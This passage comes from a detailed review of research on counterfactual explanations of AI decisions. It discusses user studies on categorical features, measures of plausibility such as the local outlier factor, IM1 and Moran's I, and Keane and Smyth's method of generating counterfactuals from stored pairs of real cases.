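Participants who saw counterfactuals were right 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.4 per cent for the causal group and 59.0 per cent for the control group. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant (p = .003), and it amounts to about four more correct answers out of 80. Half of the people in the items were over the limit, so always answering "over" would have scored 50 per cent.

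The type of feature made more difference. Between training and testing, accuracy rose by 0.5 of a standard deviation on the gender items and 0.39 on the stomach items, but did not change significantly on the three continuous features (units, weight and duration). In the testing phase, participants were more accurate on gender than on any other feature, and the gap with the continuous features was 0.78 to 0.96 of a standard deviation. People's ability to act on a feature does not explain this pattern, since they can drink less but cannot readily change their gender.

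Warren and colleagues suggest that a feature's number of possible values matters more than its type. Duration had 60 different values, weight had 36, units had four, and gender and stomach had two each. Accuracy in the testing phase was generally higher for features with fewer values. If they are right, a categorical feature with dozens of values, such as occupation, might be no easier than weight.

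The paper concludes that people more readily understand explanations that refer to categorical features. The results support the weaker claim that participants were better at judging the items about categorical features (gender and stomach), but don't show that explanations about those features helped them more. The advantage did not depend on which explanation participants received, and the control group, whose descriptions never mentioned a feature, showed much the same pattern.

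The way the researchers selected the items may also have made the categorical ones easier. For a gender item, they needed a person whose result would flip if their gender changed. Other things being equal, the formula gives women a higher blood-alcohol level than men, so only women over the limit and men under it could be used. In the testing phase, participants also saw which feature to consider in each item. Anyone who answered "over" for women and "under" for men whenever that feature was gender would have got all the gender items right.

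The same rule works for the stomach items, provided that a full stomach always lowers the estimate. It does not work for units, because a person who drank four units could be on either side of the limit. In the testing phase, participants knew which feature to consider before they answered. The rule would therefore explain why their accuracy on the two categorical features rose in that phase, whatever explanation they had seen. People may still find categories easier to learn from, but this experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of an easier rule.

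Participants' opinions of the explanations followed a different pattern from their accuracy. They rated their satisfaction on eight statements, for a total of between 8 and 40, and their trust in the app on another eight:

| Group | Correct answers | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

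The counterfactual group was significantly more satisfied and trusting than the causal group, but not significantly more accurate. It was also not significantly more satisfied than the control group, which received no explanation. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions*, which reports four experiments with 731 participants, similarly found that people judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the AI's decisions no more accurately with them. Counterfactuals did improve the decisions participants made for themselves. We can therefore use ratings like those in the Ulm studies to learn which explanations people like, but we need a separate measure of what people learn from them.

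Warren, Byrne and Keane continued the research on feature types in *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (2023) and in an extended version published in 2024. The Dublin thesis describes two further experiments, with 136 and 211 participants, and concludes from all three experiments that people understand explanations about categorical features more readily. In a separate user study, *Beyond Binary Boundaries*, Hühn and Hofer (2023) modified an existing counterfactual method to handle categorical variables in a more human-like way. Users preferred the resulting explanations, and the change affected how concrete, coherent and relevant they found them. This supports giving categorical features special treatment, though not necessarily preferring them to continuous ones.

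### Turning quantities into categories

If categorical features are easier to understand, a program could favour counterfactuals that change them. Warren, Smyth and Keane found that such counterfactuals are rare in real data, and many datasets have no categorical features. They therefore wrote a program that rewords continuous changes as categorical ones. It starts with candidate counterfactuals for the query, typically 20, and relabels the features that differ from the query. They tested two ways of relabelling these features.

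The global method splits each continuous feature at its median. In Warren and colleagues' breathalyser data, the median weight is 94 kg, so anyone heavier has a "high" weight and everyone else a "low" one. If the query weighs 90 kg and the counterfactual 100 kg, the explanation changes the weight from low to high. But if the query weighs 100 kg and the counterfactual 115 kg, both are high, and the explanation no longer shows the difference. When Warren and colleagues required every changed feature to keep its difference, the method found a counterfactual for only about 39 per cent of queries, on average over seven datasets. When they required just one to keep its difference, the figure rose to about 80 per cent, but some numerical changes then don't appear as changes of category.

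The man at the party is an example of how easily such a conflict can arise. The median drinking time among the five people in the invented data is three hours. The man drank for one hour, and the good counterfactual changes this to an hour and a half. Both times count as "low", so the method would reject his best explanation.

The local method avoids this by comparing each counterfactual only with its query. An hour and a half is longer than an hour, so the label is "higher", whatever the median. Among equally sparse candidates, the program then selects the one whose directions of change are most typical. If 15 of the 20 candidates have a higher weight than the query and five have a lower one, "higher" scores 0.75 for weight and "lower" scores 0.25. A candidate's typicality is the average of these scores over the features it changes.

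Choosing counterfactuals by direction instead of distance puts them only slightly farther from the query. Warren and colleagues divided the average distance from query to counterfactual by the average distance between real cases on opposite sides of the boundary, so a score below 1 means the counterfactuals were closer, on average, than the real pairs. The local method scored about 0.99 and the global one 1.05. A method that picked the closest candidate scored 0.93, and one that picked the sparsest and then the closest scored 0.96. The difference between this last method and the local one was not statistically significant.

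These distances are calculated from the original numbers, before the program replaces them with labels, so they cannot measure how much precision is lost. The drinker would learn that drinking over a longer period would have kept him under the limit, but not whether "longer" means half an hour or three hours. He would therefore no longer know roughly where the decision boundary is.

The label can also make the explanation false. The applicant who earned $32,000 needed $40,000 to get the loan. The claim that she would have got it with a higher income is true only on a generous reading, because $32,001 is higher and would not have been enough. The global method has the same weakness whenever the median and the decision boundary differ. A vague label also fits poorly with the EU court's suggestion that an explanation might say how far a change in the data would have altered the result.

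Warren and colleagues recognise that a person who hears "higher" does not learn whether the value is high in absolute terms. They think the labels suit people who want a general idea of how a system works, such as someone auditing it for fairness, and cases where exact figures might give away personal data or help someone copy the model. For anyone who needs more, the program can add the original numbers. That would make the drinker's explanation precise again, but he would again have to read the quantities that the labels were meant to spare him.

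## Plausibility: four meanings of one word

Under the heading of plausibility, Keane and Smyth raise two complaints. A counterfactual may be an invalid data point, which no real case could match, or it may call for a change that is difficult or impossible to make. Some researchers respond by locking features such as gender, or by letting users set limits on features such as salary.The Dublin group's 2021 survey covered 100 counterfactual methods. All their designers claimed to produce explanations that were plausible, or something similar such as "feasible" or "helpful", but they had different things in mind. A plausible counterfactual could be one that:

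- is close to the query and to the decision boundary;
- changes the right features, meaning those that can change (mutable), that the person can do something about (actionable) or that make causal sense;
- fits the distribution of the training data;
- comes from real cases in the data.

Most designers based these claims on intuition and supported them with a computed score that measured much the same thing. If a designer builds a program to keep its counterfactuals within the training distribution, reporting that they fall within it shows that the program works as intended, but not whether people find them plausible.

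### Four counterfactuals for one clerk

Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan to a 34-year-old woman who rents her flat and earns $30,000 as a clerk. Let us stipulate that each of these changes would have led to approval:

| Counterfactual | Close? | Right features? | Fits the data? | Real case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $1 million | No | Yes, unless income has an upper limit | No | No |
| Be a man | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps |
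| Be 140 years old | No | Yes, unless age has an upper limit | No | No |
| Be a particular past customer, a surgeon of 58 who owns her house and earns $250,000 | No | Yes, on paper | Yes | Yes |

No column of the table rejects all four counterfactuals. Closeness allows the change of gender, at least if a mismatch in gender adds only 1 to the distance. A rule that age may rise but not fall allows an age of 140. The surgeon is fully plausible in one sense, because she is a real person, but she differs from the clerk in so many ways that the clerk cannot tell which differences mattered.

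A designer could require a counterfactual to pass all four tests. But if closeness is part of what "plausible" means, we can no longer ask whether people find close counterfactuals more plausible, because they would be more plausible by definition.

### Fit with what people know

Keane studied plausibility as a psychologist long before he wrote about counterfactual explanations. In *A Model of Plausibility*, Connell and Keane (2006) hold that a scenario is plausible if it fits what people already know. It should have support from several separate pieces of knowledge, need no complicated explanation and require as little conjecture as possible. We readily believe that a balloon landed on a pin and burst, but to believe that it melted, we have to suppose that the pin was extremely hot.

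They turned this theory into a program that reads a pair of short sentences and rates their plausibility from 0 to 10. For example, given that a pack saw a fox and the hounds growled, the program searches its stored knowledge for ways to connect the two events. Dogs are predators and foxes are prey, so one possible connection is that the dogs growled because they were hunting the fox. The program also marks any connection that depends on something not in the sentences, such as another animal arriving. In a simulation, its ratings closely matched people's.

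Connell and Keane (2004) found that people rated sentence pairs as most plausible when one event seemed to cause the other. Pairs in which the second sentence described something in the first ranked second, pairs in which one event simply came after the other ranked third, and unrelated pairs ranked last. Changing the statistical distribution of the words had no reliable effect on the ratings. This result is a reason to doubt that people judge plausibility by how often things occur together, although word statistics are not the same as statistics about loan applicants.

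One of Connell and Keane's examples shows why counting typical features might not work either. It compares a small creature that has wings and nests in trees but cannot fly with a large-winged creature that cannot fly and nests on the ground. The first has more typical bird features, but the second seems a more plausible bird because we expect flightless birds to nest on the ground. By the same reasoning, a clerk who finishes a degree and then earns $45,000 might be more believable than one who simply earns $45,000, even though the first counterfactual changes more features.

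Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* that, of the four meanings, fit with the training data comes closest to this account. They add that psychologists have not usually equated plausibility with similarity, although Stanley and colleagues found that the two go together to some extent. But the training data record the lender's past customers, whereas people judge plausibility by their own knowledge. The clerk knows what clerks earn at her firm but may know nothing about the lender's customers.

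Byrne's work bears on the related question of what people change when they imagine alternatives themselves. They tend to undo exceptional events rather than normal ones, and actions rather than failures to act. They also tend to change things within someone's control, and the most recent of several independent events. Someone who has an accident after taking an unusual route home is likely to think "if only I had gone the usual way".

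A table of loan applicants rarely contains the information needed to imitate this. Suppose the clerk earned $36,000 until last month, when she chose to cut her hours. She would probably think first that she should have kept her old hours, but the lender's table contains only her current income. We should also be careful about using these findings to choose explanations, because the alternatives people think of unprompted may not teach them the most about a model. The clerk can think of her old hours without help, but she may need the lender to tell her that the length of the loan mattered.

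### Plausible changes and possible actions

A plausible counterfactual need not be actionable. A male clerk is a plausible applicant, but the woman who applied cannot act on a counterfactual that changes her sex. Her age is mutable but not actionable, because she will be a year older next year whatever she does. Conversely, an actionable counterfactual can be implausible. She could easily ask to borrow $1, but a loan application for that amount would be very unusual.

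Researchers usually score actionability with a list of rules. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a typical measure, which is the share of counterfactuals that leave immutable features such as sex unchanged and keep other features within set limits. The share is easy to compute once someone has written the rules.

The rules are harder to write than they look. Delaney and colleagues summarise a user study by Kirfel and Liefgreen, in which people's views of how good and comprehensible an explanation was depended on whether it involved actionable or mutable features rather than immutable ones. But Kirfel and Liefgreen also suggested that these categories are often hard to define and not clear-cut in human life. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) reports two user studies, on credit scoring and staff turnover, in which participants'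 ratings of explanations depended significantly on their role.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan raise the more basic objection that a change in a feature is not an action. To raise her income by $5,000, the clerk might work extra evenings, look for another job or take in a lodger, and each has its own drawbacks and side effects. A new job would reset her length of employment. Whether income is actionable therefore depends on which actions are open to her and what else they would change, and the lender's table does not record this.

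Excluding features that people cannot change can also hide discrimination, as the choice of distance measure can in Hinns and colleagues' example. The Dublin survey cites a finding by Lakkaraju and Bastani that explanations which avoid sensitive features such as gender and race can mislead people into trusting a model more. It makes sense to hold gender fixed when the explanation is meant as advice, but not when someone wants to know whether the lender treated them fairly.

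### How programs score fit with the data

Computed plausibility usually means a score for how well the counterfactual fits the training data. There are several ways to calculate one.

The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around the counterfactual with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours:

LOF(x′) = average density around the k nearest neighbours of x′ / density around x′

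If we ignore a refinement in how the full method measures distance, density is 1 divided by the average distance to the k nearest cases. If the counterfactual is on average 6 units from its ten nearest neighbours, and they are on average 2 units from theirs, its score is (1/2)/(1/6) = 3. A score near 1 means the counterfactual is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much higher score means it is isolated. Some software reverses and shifts the scale, so that higher scores are better and the cut-off is zero.

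A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of the training cases, leaving roughly a chosen fraction outside. The test is which side of that boundary the counterfactual falls on. The Dublin group used it to show that the artificial EEG recording with the spike was out-of-distribution.

A density model estimates how common cases like the counterfactual are. One simple version places a small mound over each training case, adds up the mounds and takes the height at x′. Typical people therefore score well. The surgeon would score poorly if few customers earn anything like $250,000, even though she is real. She might do better under the local outlier factor, because her nearest neighbours are also in a thinly populated part of the data.

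Other scores use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs inputs well if they resemble its training data and badly if they don't. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, train one autoencoder on each class and compare their errors:

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_new(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_old(x′)‖² + ε)

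AE_new is the autoencoder for the counterfactual's class, AE_old is the one for the query's class, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the counterfactual and its reconstruction. A lower score is better, and a score below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like its new class than its old one.

Van Looveren and Klaise compare classes because a counterfactual can fit the data as a whole but not the class it is supposed to belong to. Suppose a model values a house at under £500,000, and adding bedrooms would raise the valuation above that. The altered house is still fairly similar to houses in general, but it has less floor space than is typical of houses worth more than £500,000. Van Looveren and Klaise found the same problem with handwritten digits. In one example, the network classified a 5 as a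 3 after a few changes, but the image still looked like a 5 and had an IM1 of 1.81. A counterfactual that changed more of the image and looked like a 6 had an IM1 of 1.04.

However, IM1 is a ratio, so it does not measure whether either reconstruction is good. If an image is meaningless noise and the two autoencoders reconstruct it with errors of 40 and 80, its IM1 is about 0.5, which is better than either digit's score.

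### Pockets with no real cases

Models can also behave oddly in small regions of the input space where they have little or no data. A lender's model might refuse almost all applicants like the clerk but approve those who earn between $31,200 and $31,400, although no real customer in that range ever got a loan. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) looked for such pockets in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a real training case that the model correctly puts in the same class, and the path never crosses the decision boundary. They worry that an explanation may otherwise reflect a quirk of the model. A doctor trying to understand a diagnosis, for example, would have little use for an explanation that no existing medical case supports.

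They first measured how common such pockets are. For each query, they drew a ball around it that reached the nearest correctly classified case of another class, and filled the ball with random points. They kept the points that the model assigned to that class, linked those that were close together, and checked whether each group connected to a real case, looking further out if necessary. Across five combinations of data and model, between 29 and 81 per cent of queries had at least one unconnected counterfactual nearby. The highest figure came from data on criminal reoffending, where on average 27 per cent of the nearby counterfactuals were unconnected.

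Laugel and colleagues then tested three existing methods, using only queries for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unconnected. Between 63 and 100 per cent of the counterfactuals the methods produced were justified, depending on the method and the data.

Later papers report this result differently. The Dublin survey says up to 36 per cent of some methods' counterfactuals were out-of-distribution, and Delaney and colleagues give 30 per cent for some domains. The 30 per cent appears to be one method's result on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and the 36 per cent is probably the other two methods' 37 per cent on the same data. The test included only the risky queries, so neither number is a general failure rate. Even among these queries, only 2 to 6 per cent of counterfactuals were unconnected in the reoffending data. Very few of the irises can have been risky queries,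 since on average only 0.05 per cent of the counterfactuals near an iris were unconnected.

Laugel and colleagues also did not measure whether counterfactuals were out-of-distribution. They note that some models, such as logistic regression, never produce unconnected counterfactuals. Logistic regression divides the input space with a single flat boundary, so a path within the approved side can connect any approved customer to any other point on that side. If such a model approved a 140-year-old with an income of $1 million, that counterfactual would be justified, although it is unlike anyone in the data. An unconnected pocket can also lie among many real cases of the other class.

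An unconnected counterfactual is still true of the model. Like the one about the loan that depended on another £3 of income, it may be useful to an auditor but a poor guide for the applicant.

### Borrowing from real cases

Keane and Smyth propose to avoid invalid data points by using the training data. Real cases are "real experiences" from the domain, they argue, and so have an inherent plausibility. This is convincing when the counterfactual is a complete real case, such as the query's nearest unlike neighbour. Such a case must be possible, barring errors in the records. (If someone once mistyped a customer's age as 140, the data contain a 140-year-old.)

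However, close real cases are often unavailable, so Keane and Smyth's own method copies up to two values from a real case into the query. They expect the result to be more plausible than one with arbitrary values, because every value in it comes from a real case. But real values can combine into an impossible case. For example, if the query is a 22-year-old and the program copies "20 years with the same employer" from a 50-year-old customer, the result describes a person who could not exist.

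Copying two values from the same case helps because those values fit each other, and starting from a case that resembles the query also helps. But neither step guarantees that the copied values fit the unchanged ones, and a limit of two changes may prevent the program from correcting a third feature that no longer fits, such as the 22-year-old's age.

*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) addresses such combinations with a program that, during its search, penalises counterfactuals that violate dependencies between features. The program can learn these dependencies from data, or an expert can specify them. Some are linear, so that changing one feature requires a proportionate change in another. Others are conditional probabilities, which can rule out combinations altogether. In the paper's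 example, the probability that a man is pregnant is zero. The program should also penalise the counterfactual about the young employee with 20 years' service, provided that the data or the expert supply the relevant rule.

### A typical case can still be a bad explanation

People might still reject a counterfactual that fits the data, including the dependencies between features, partly because most of these scores depend only on the counterfactual. The local outlier factor, the one-class support vector machine and the density model ignore the query, and IM1 uses only its class. If the clerk is told that she would have got the loan as a man, all of them measure how well an ordinary male clerk fits the data, and he fits it well. She might object to the change from her own case to his.

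People also know things that are not in the data. A model of house prices might have been trained on data from a city where nearly every expensive house has a garage. A counterfactual that adds a garage to a terraced house would then fit the data well, but the owner knows there is no room for one.

People do not necessarily reject counterfactuals that do not fit the data, either. If none of a lender's past customers was over 70, a 75-year-old applicant is out-of-distribution but easy to imagine. The Dublin survey treats it as an open question whether people find out-of-distribution counterfactuals implausible. It adds that even if they do, the remaining counterfactuals may be plausible but are not guaranteed to be.

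### When the scores disagree

The scores would be easier to trust if they agreed with one another. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) reran five counterfactual methods on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with nine neural-network designs. They used each method to turn 100 images into every other possible class, then compared several measures of plausibility, including IM1.

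Another measure is called "implausibility", but here it is calculated as the average similarity between the counterfactual and a sample of real images from the class it is supposed to belong to, so a higher score is better. Kareem and colleagues also introduced their own measure, based on Moran's I, a statistic from geography. Moran's I is near 1 when neighbouring pixels are alike, near 0 when the pixels are random, and near −1 when they alternate like a chessboard.

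These are the average scores for the digits:

| Method | IM1 (lower is better) | Similarity to real images (higher is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method | 1.08 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Method based on Wachter and colleagues | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| PIECE | 3.03 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| C-Min-Edit | 3.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Min-Edit | 3.46 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

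IM1 ranks the methods in almost the opposite order from the other two measures. The method that does best on IM1 comes from the people who invented IM1, and it comes last on the other two. The IM1 averages for the bottom three methods are unreliable. Their standard deviations are around 10, so a few very bad images probably account for much of the difference.

The disagreement also appears across individual images, where Kareem and colleagues used a rank correlation, which extreme scores can't distort in this way. IM1 and similarity to real images should have a strong negative correlation, because plausible images should score low on IM1 and high on similarity. The correlation was 0.014 across 22,877 digits and −0.066 across 12,353 photographs, so the two measures were almost unrelated. Moran's I and similarity to real images agreed somewhat better, with correlations of 0.262 and 0.17. Kareem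 and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different aspects of plausibility, that none is enough alone, and that checking with people may be essential.

Some of this disagreement is expected, because the measures detect different faults. Moran's I detects scattered or chequered pixels but not whether the image looks like the right digit, so a counterfactual that is almost identical to the original scores well. Kareem and colleagues explain the high score of the method based on Wachter and colleagues in this way. Such an image would score badly on IM1 because it still resembles its old class.

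The averages also leave out every attempt that failed. PIECE, which Keane developed with Eoin Kenny, has the best or joint best score on two of the three measures for digits, but it produced a counterfactual of the requested class in only 27 per cent of attempts. If it succeeded mainly on the easier changes, such as turning a 4 into a 9, its scores would look better than those of a method that also succeeded on harder ones.

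## Finding good counterfactuals in real data

Borrowing from real cases is easiest when the data already contain good counterfactuals, so Keane and Smyth began by counting them. They chose 20 datasets that were common in work on case-based reasoning from the UCI repository, a public collection for testing machine-learning programs. The smallest dataset describes 150 irises and the largest 9,291 drinkers, and each has between four and 60 features.

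In each dataset, they paired every case with every case from a different class and counted the features on which the two differed. Two values had to be identical to count as a match. A pair was good if it differed in no more than two features, the limit they had drawn from research on category learning. These are the results for six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs compared | One difference | Two differences | Three differences |
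|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 9,291 | 7 | 19 million | 0% | 1.5% | 23% |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 7,500 | 0% | 0.3% | 8.8% |
| Votes | 435 | 17 | 44,800 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 8 | 855,300 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 10 | 15.6 million | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| German credit | 914 | 20 | 177,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 20 datasets had a measurable share of one-feature pairs, and the 17 outside the first three rows had no measurable share of two-feature pairs either. In most of them, nearly all pairs differed in five or more features. Keane and Smyth concluded that good counterfactuals are rare. They also used a formula for blood alcohol to generate more than 50 samples of drinkers, and reported that good counterfactuals were absent from all of those too.

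Other researchers have accepted this conclusion. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain with real cases, Poché and Hervier (2023) attribute the shortage to low density, meaning that the cases are spread too thinly for many of them to have a close and sparse counterpart in another class.

Pairs of cases that differ in only a few features quickly become rare as the number of features grows. Suppose that two cases have a one-half chance of agreeing on each feature, independently of the others. With five features, half of all pairs differ in at most two. With 20 features, only about one pair in 5,000 does.

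### Pairs and queries

The table gives shares of pairs, but someone who wants an explanation needs only one good pair that includes their own case. With 50 approved and 50 refused loan applicants, there are 2,500 possible pairs of one approved and one refused applicant. If each applicant has exactly one good counterpart in the other class, only 50 pairs, or 2 per cent, are good, yet every applicant can have a good explanation.

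The blood-alcohol data may be a real example of this. Of the 19 million pairs, 1.5 per cent is about 285,000, and each pair provides a counterfactual for two people. That is about 61 good counterfactuals per person on average, so the data does not lack them. They could be spread very unevenly, with some people having hundreds and others none, but we cannot tell from the share of pairs.

The same reasoning gives a firm limit for Iris because it has so few pairs. About 22 of its 7,500 pairs (0.3 per cent) are good, and these can include at most about 45 of the 150 flowers, so at least two-thirds of the flowers have no good counterfactual. Votes has the same percentage but about 134 good pairs, which could involve as many as 268 of the 435 cases, or as few as two dozen if the same cases keep recurring.

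Even a reported zero may not mean that a dataset has no good pairs. If the percentages are rounded to one decimal place, a zero could be any value below 0.05 per cent. For Abalone, a dataset about sea snails, that allows up to 7,800 good pairs, or nearly four per snail.

Exact matching also makes good pairs look rarer than they are, because it counts even trivial differences in continuous features. When Keane and Smyth allowed a tolerance of 1 per cent, the share of good pairs rose but typically stayed very low.

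They also give two figures that count cases rather than pairs. Just over 20 per cent of the Abalone cases have a good counterfactual with a tolerance of 0.02, as do about 4 per cent of the cases in a dataset on liver disorders with a tolerance of 0.025. The Abalone figure is much higher than the 0 per cent in the table, but both the matching rule and the unit being counted have changed, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the difference.

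Warren and colleagues later counted the cases in seven datasets that had a counterfactual with two differences, using their tolerance of a fifth of a standard deviation. They included only counterfactuals that changed at least one categorical feature, so their figures are minimums. In a blood-alcohol dataset of 4,748 people, 27.4 per cent had such a counterfactual, as did 73.7 per cent in a dataset on contraceptive choice. No case had one in the other five datasets, which cover heart disease, horse colic, thyroid disease and credit. Widening the tolerance to as much as a full standard deviation made no material difference.

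The two datasets with many good counterfactuals have five and nine features, while the other five have between 13 and 28. This fits the calculation above and suggests that the number of features matters more than how strict the matching is. Keane and Smyth's conclusion seems right for datasets with a dozen or more features, but too broad for those with fewer, including the blood-alcohol data, their main example.

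### Explanatory coverage

For their second experiment, Keane and Smyth switched to a measure that counts cases. They call it explanatory coverage, by analogy with an older measure in case-based reasoning, the share of problems that a collection of cases can solve. For a collection C, the set of covered cases is

Covered(C) = {c′ ∈ C : some other case c ∈ C explains c′}

and coverage is the size of this set as a share of the whole collection:

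Coverage(C) = |Covered(C)| / |C|

Here, a case c explains another case c′, making them a good pair, if they belong to different classes and differ in no more than two features. Coverage is the share of cases that at least one other case explains. For the 100 loan applicants, coverage is 100 per cent, although only 2 per cent of the pairs are good. When a program generates counterfactuals, coverage is instead the share of queries for which it finds a good one.

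### Building a counterfactual from a stored pair

Keane and Smyth's method uses the few good pairs in the data as templates for explaining other cases. It first collects every pair of real cases that are good counterfactuals for each other. Either case can be the query, so it stores each pair in both directions. It also records which features match, within the tolerance, and which one or two differ.

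Suppose the party app puts a woman over the limit, and no real case in its data is a good counterfactual for her. The figures here are invented:

| | Weight | Duration | Gender | Stomach | Units | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 60 kg | 1.5 hours | Female | Empty | 5 | Over |
| Stored pair, Anna | 72 kg | 2 hours | Female | Empty | 5 | Over |
| Stored pair, Beth | 72 kg | 3 hours | Female | Empty | 4.5 | Under |
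| First attempt | 60 kg | 3 hours | Female | Empty | 4.5 | Over |
| Neighbour, Clare | 64 kg | 3.5 hours | Female | Full | 4 | Under |
| Second attempt | 60 kg | 3.5 hours | Female | Empty | 4 | Under |

The program goes through five steps:

1. It looks for the stored pair whose first member is most similar to the query and in the same class. This is the pair of Anna and Beth, who differ only in duration and units.
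2. Wherever Anna and Beth match, it keeps the query's own values, so the woman still weighs 60 kg and has an empty stomach.
3. Where they differ, it copies Beth's values, which are three hours and 4.5 units. This gives the first attempt.
4. It runs the model on the first attempt. If the class had changed, the program could stop here, but the woman is still over the limit because she is lighter than Beth.
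5. It goes through the real people who are under the limit, starting with those most similar to the query, and copies their values for duration and units only. Clare's values bring the woman under the limit, so the second attempt becomes the explanation.

Keane and Smyth call the last step adaptation. If no neighbour's values change the class, the method fails and the woman gets no explanation.

The stored pair mainly determines which features to change. Keane and Smyth reason that the features on which Anna and Beth differ are solely responsible for their different results, so those features should matter for someone like Anna too. When the program uses a tolerance, the first claim is only approximately true, because small differences in the "matching" features may also have helped to change the class. The step from Anna to the query is also a guess, so the program has to use the model to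 check the result.

Another weakness is that the program copies values rather than the size of the change. If the woman had already been drinking for four hours, the first attempt would have cut this to three, making a result under the limit less likely. Adaptation can repair such an attempt only if it finds a neighbour with more suitable values.

In *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024) call this method "endogenous", meaning that it builds counterfactuals from values in existing data. They say this makes the results more plausible, whereas other methods may produce combinations of features that do not occur in the data. But endogenous methods can also produce such combinations, like the 22-year-old with 20 years' service.

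### Results on five datasets

Keane and Smyth tested the method on five datasets. In each of ten rounds, they held back a random tenth of the cases as queries, collected the good pairs from the rest, and tried to generate a counterfactual for each query. They used a tolerance of 1 to 2 per cent. These are the averages over the five datasets:

| | Coverage | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases only | About 11% | 1 (by definition) |
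| After copying from the stored pair | Just over 40% | About 1.2 |
| After adaptation | Just under 94% | About 1.1 |

So even with a tolerance, and counting cases instead of pairs, roughly nine cases in ten had no good counterfactual in the data. This is better evidence of a shortage than the survey of 20 datasets. The method largely overcomes the shortage. In a dataset of 6,400 wines, for example, only 6 per cent of cases initially had a good counterfactual, but the 559 stored pairs raised coverage to almost 90 per cent.

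Relative distance, which Warren and colleagues later used for their relabelled counterfactuals, is here the average distance from a query to its generated counterfactual, divided by the average distance between the two cases in a good real pair. After the copying step, the liver data had the worst result, at about 1.55. After adaptation, three of the five datasets were below 1, but the average was 1.1, so the other two must have been well above 1. When Keane and Smyth ran both steps and kept the closer counterfactual, all five datasets were below 1.

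The two distances in this ratio come from different sets of cases. Only about a tenth of cases have a good real counterfactual, and these are presumably in crowded parts of the data, where most cases have close neighbours. The generated counterfactuals also cover more isolated cases, so a relative distance of 1.1 is better than it may seem.

The coverage figure is harder to interpret as a success because the method never changes more than two features, so every counterfactual it returns is good by Keane and Smyth's definition. Coverage of 94 per cent means that the program nearly always returns something. It doesn't show whether people would find the result clear, believable or useful. Keane and Smyth say that testing this would take a series of user trials. They measured distance instead, assuming that closer counterfactuals are more likely to be useful.

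High coverage also doesn't require real cases. The program succeeds only when changing one or two features flips the model's prediction, so a program that tried every possible value for every pair of features would succeed at least as often. High coverage therefore shows that most queries are within a two-feature change of the decision boundary, even though real cases on the other side rarely differ from them by so few features. The real cases supply realistic values for the changed features, but neither coverage nor distance measures how realistic the whole counterfactual is.

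### A second test on 40 datasets

Keane and Smyth's program was not publicly available, so Brughmans and colleagues wrote their own version and ran it on 200 queries from each of 40 datasets. It found a counterfactual for 62.7 per cent of queries when the model was a neural network and 48.3 per cent when it was a random forest, which combines the class predictions of many decision trees.

Both figures are far below 94 per cent, but the tests differed in several ways. In their paper on *CEL*, a library for comparing counterfactual methods, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) warn that studies often use different models, measures and divisions of the data, which limits how far we can compare their results. One of Brughmans and colleagues' datasets had 168 features, and changing only two of them will often achieve little.

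The choice of model may also matter. Keane and Smyth checked their counterfactuals with a nearest-neighbour model, which gives an input the class of the most similar real cases. Copying values from people who are under the limit makes the query more similar to them. That similarity directly affects a nearest-neighbour model's prediction, but it might not directly affect the prediction of a neural network or a random forest.

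How much coverage matters depends on the use. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, so Brughmans and colleagues consider a method useless for this purpose if it leaves some refusals unexplained. They add that a customs officer who gets no explanation for a fraud alert may wrongly conclude that the model was unsure. Their own method always finds a counterfactual because it has no limit on the number of changes, so it can keep copying values from a real case of the other class until the query matches that case.

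They also ranked ten methods on each query and averaged the ranks. Keane and Smyth's method came last on plausibility, measured by how well an autoencoder could reconstruct the counterfactuals, with an average rank of about 6.7 for both models. Plausibility is the method's main selling point, but the average mixes implausible explanations with missing ones, because a method that found no counterfactual for a query received the worst rank for it.

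The ranks for sparsity show how much this can distort the comparison. With the random forest, Keane and Smyth's method had an average rank of 5.10, slightly worse than the 4.73 of a method that returns the nearest unlike neighbour unedited. Keane and Smyth's method never changes more than two features, so it can hardly lose to unedited neighbours on sparsity unless its failures count heavily against it. The plausibility ranks have the same problem, so they are weak evidence about the counterfactuals that the method did produce.

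### Using more than one pair

Smyth and Keane (2022), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, revised the method so that it no longer depends on a single stored pair. In the party example, the nearest pair differs in duration and units, so the original program can change only those two features. If changing them is not enough, the program fails, even if another pair would have shown that eating dinner was sufficient. The nearest pair also need not lead to the closest counterfactual, since a pair less similar to the query may contain values nearer to the query's own. And if the nearest pair differs in something the woman cannot change, such as her gender, the program cannot offer her a different counterfactual.

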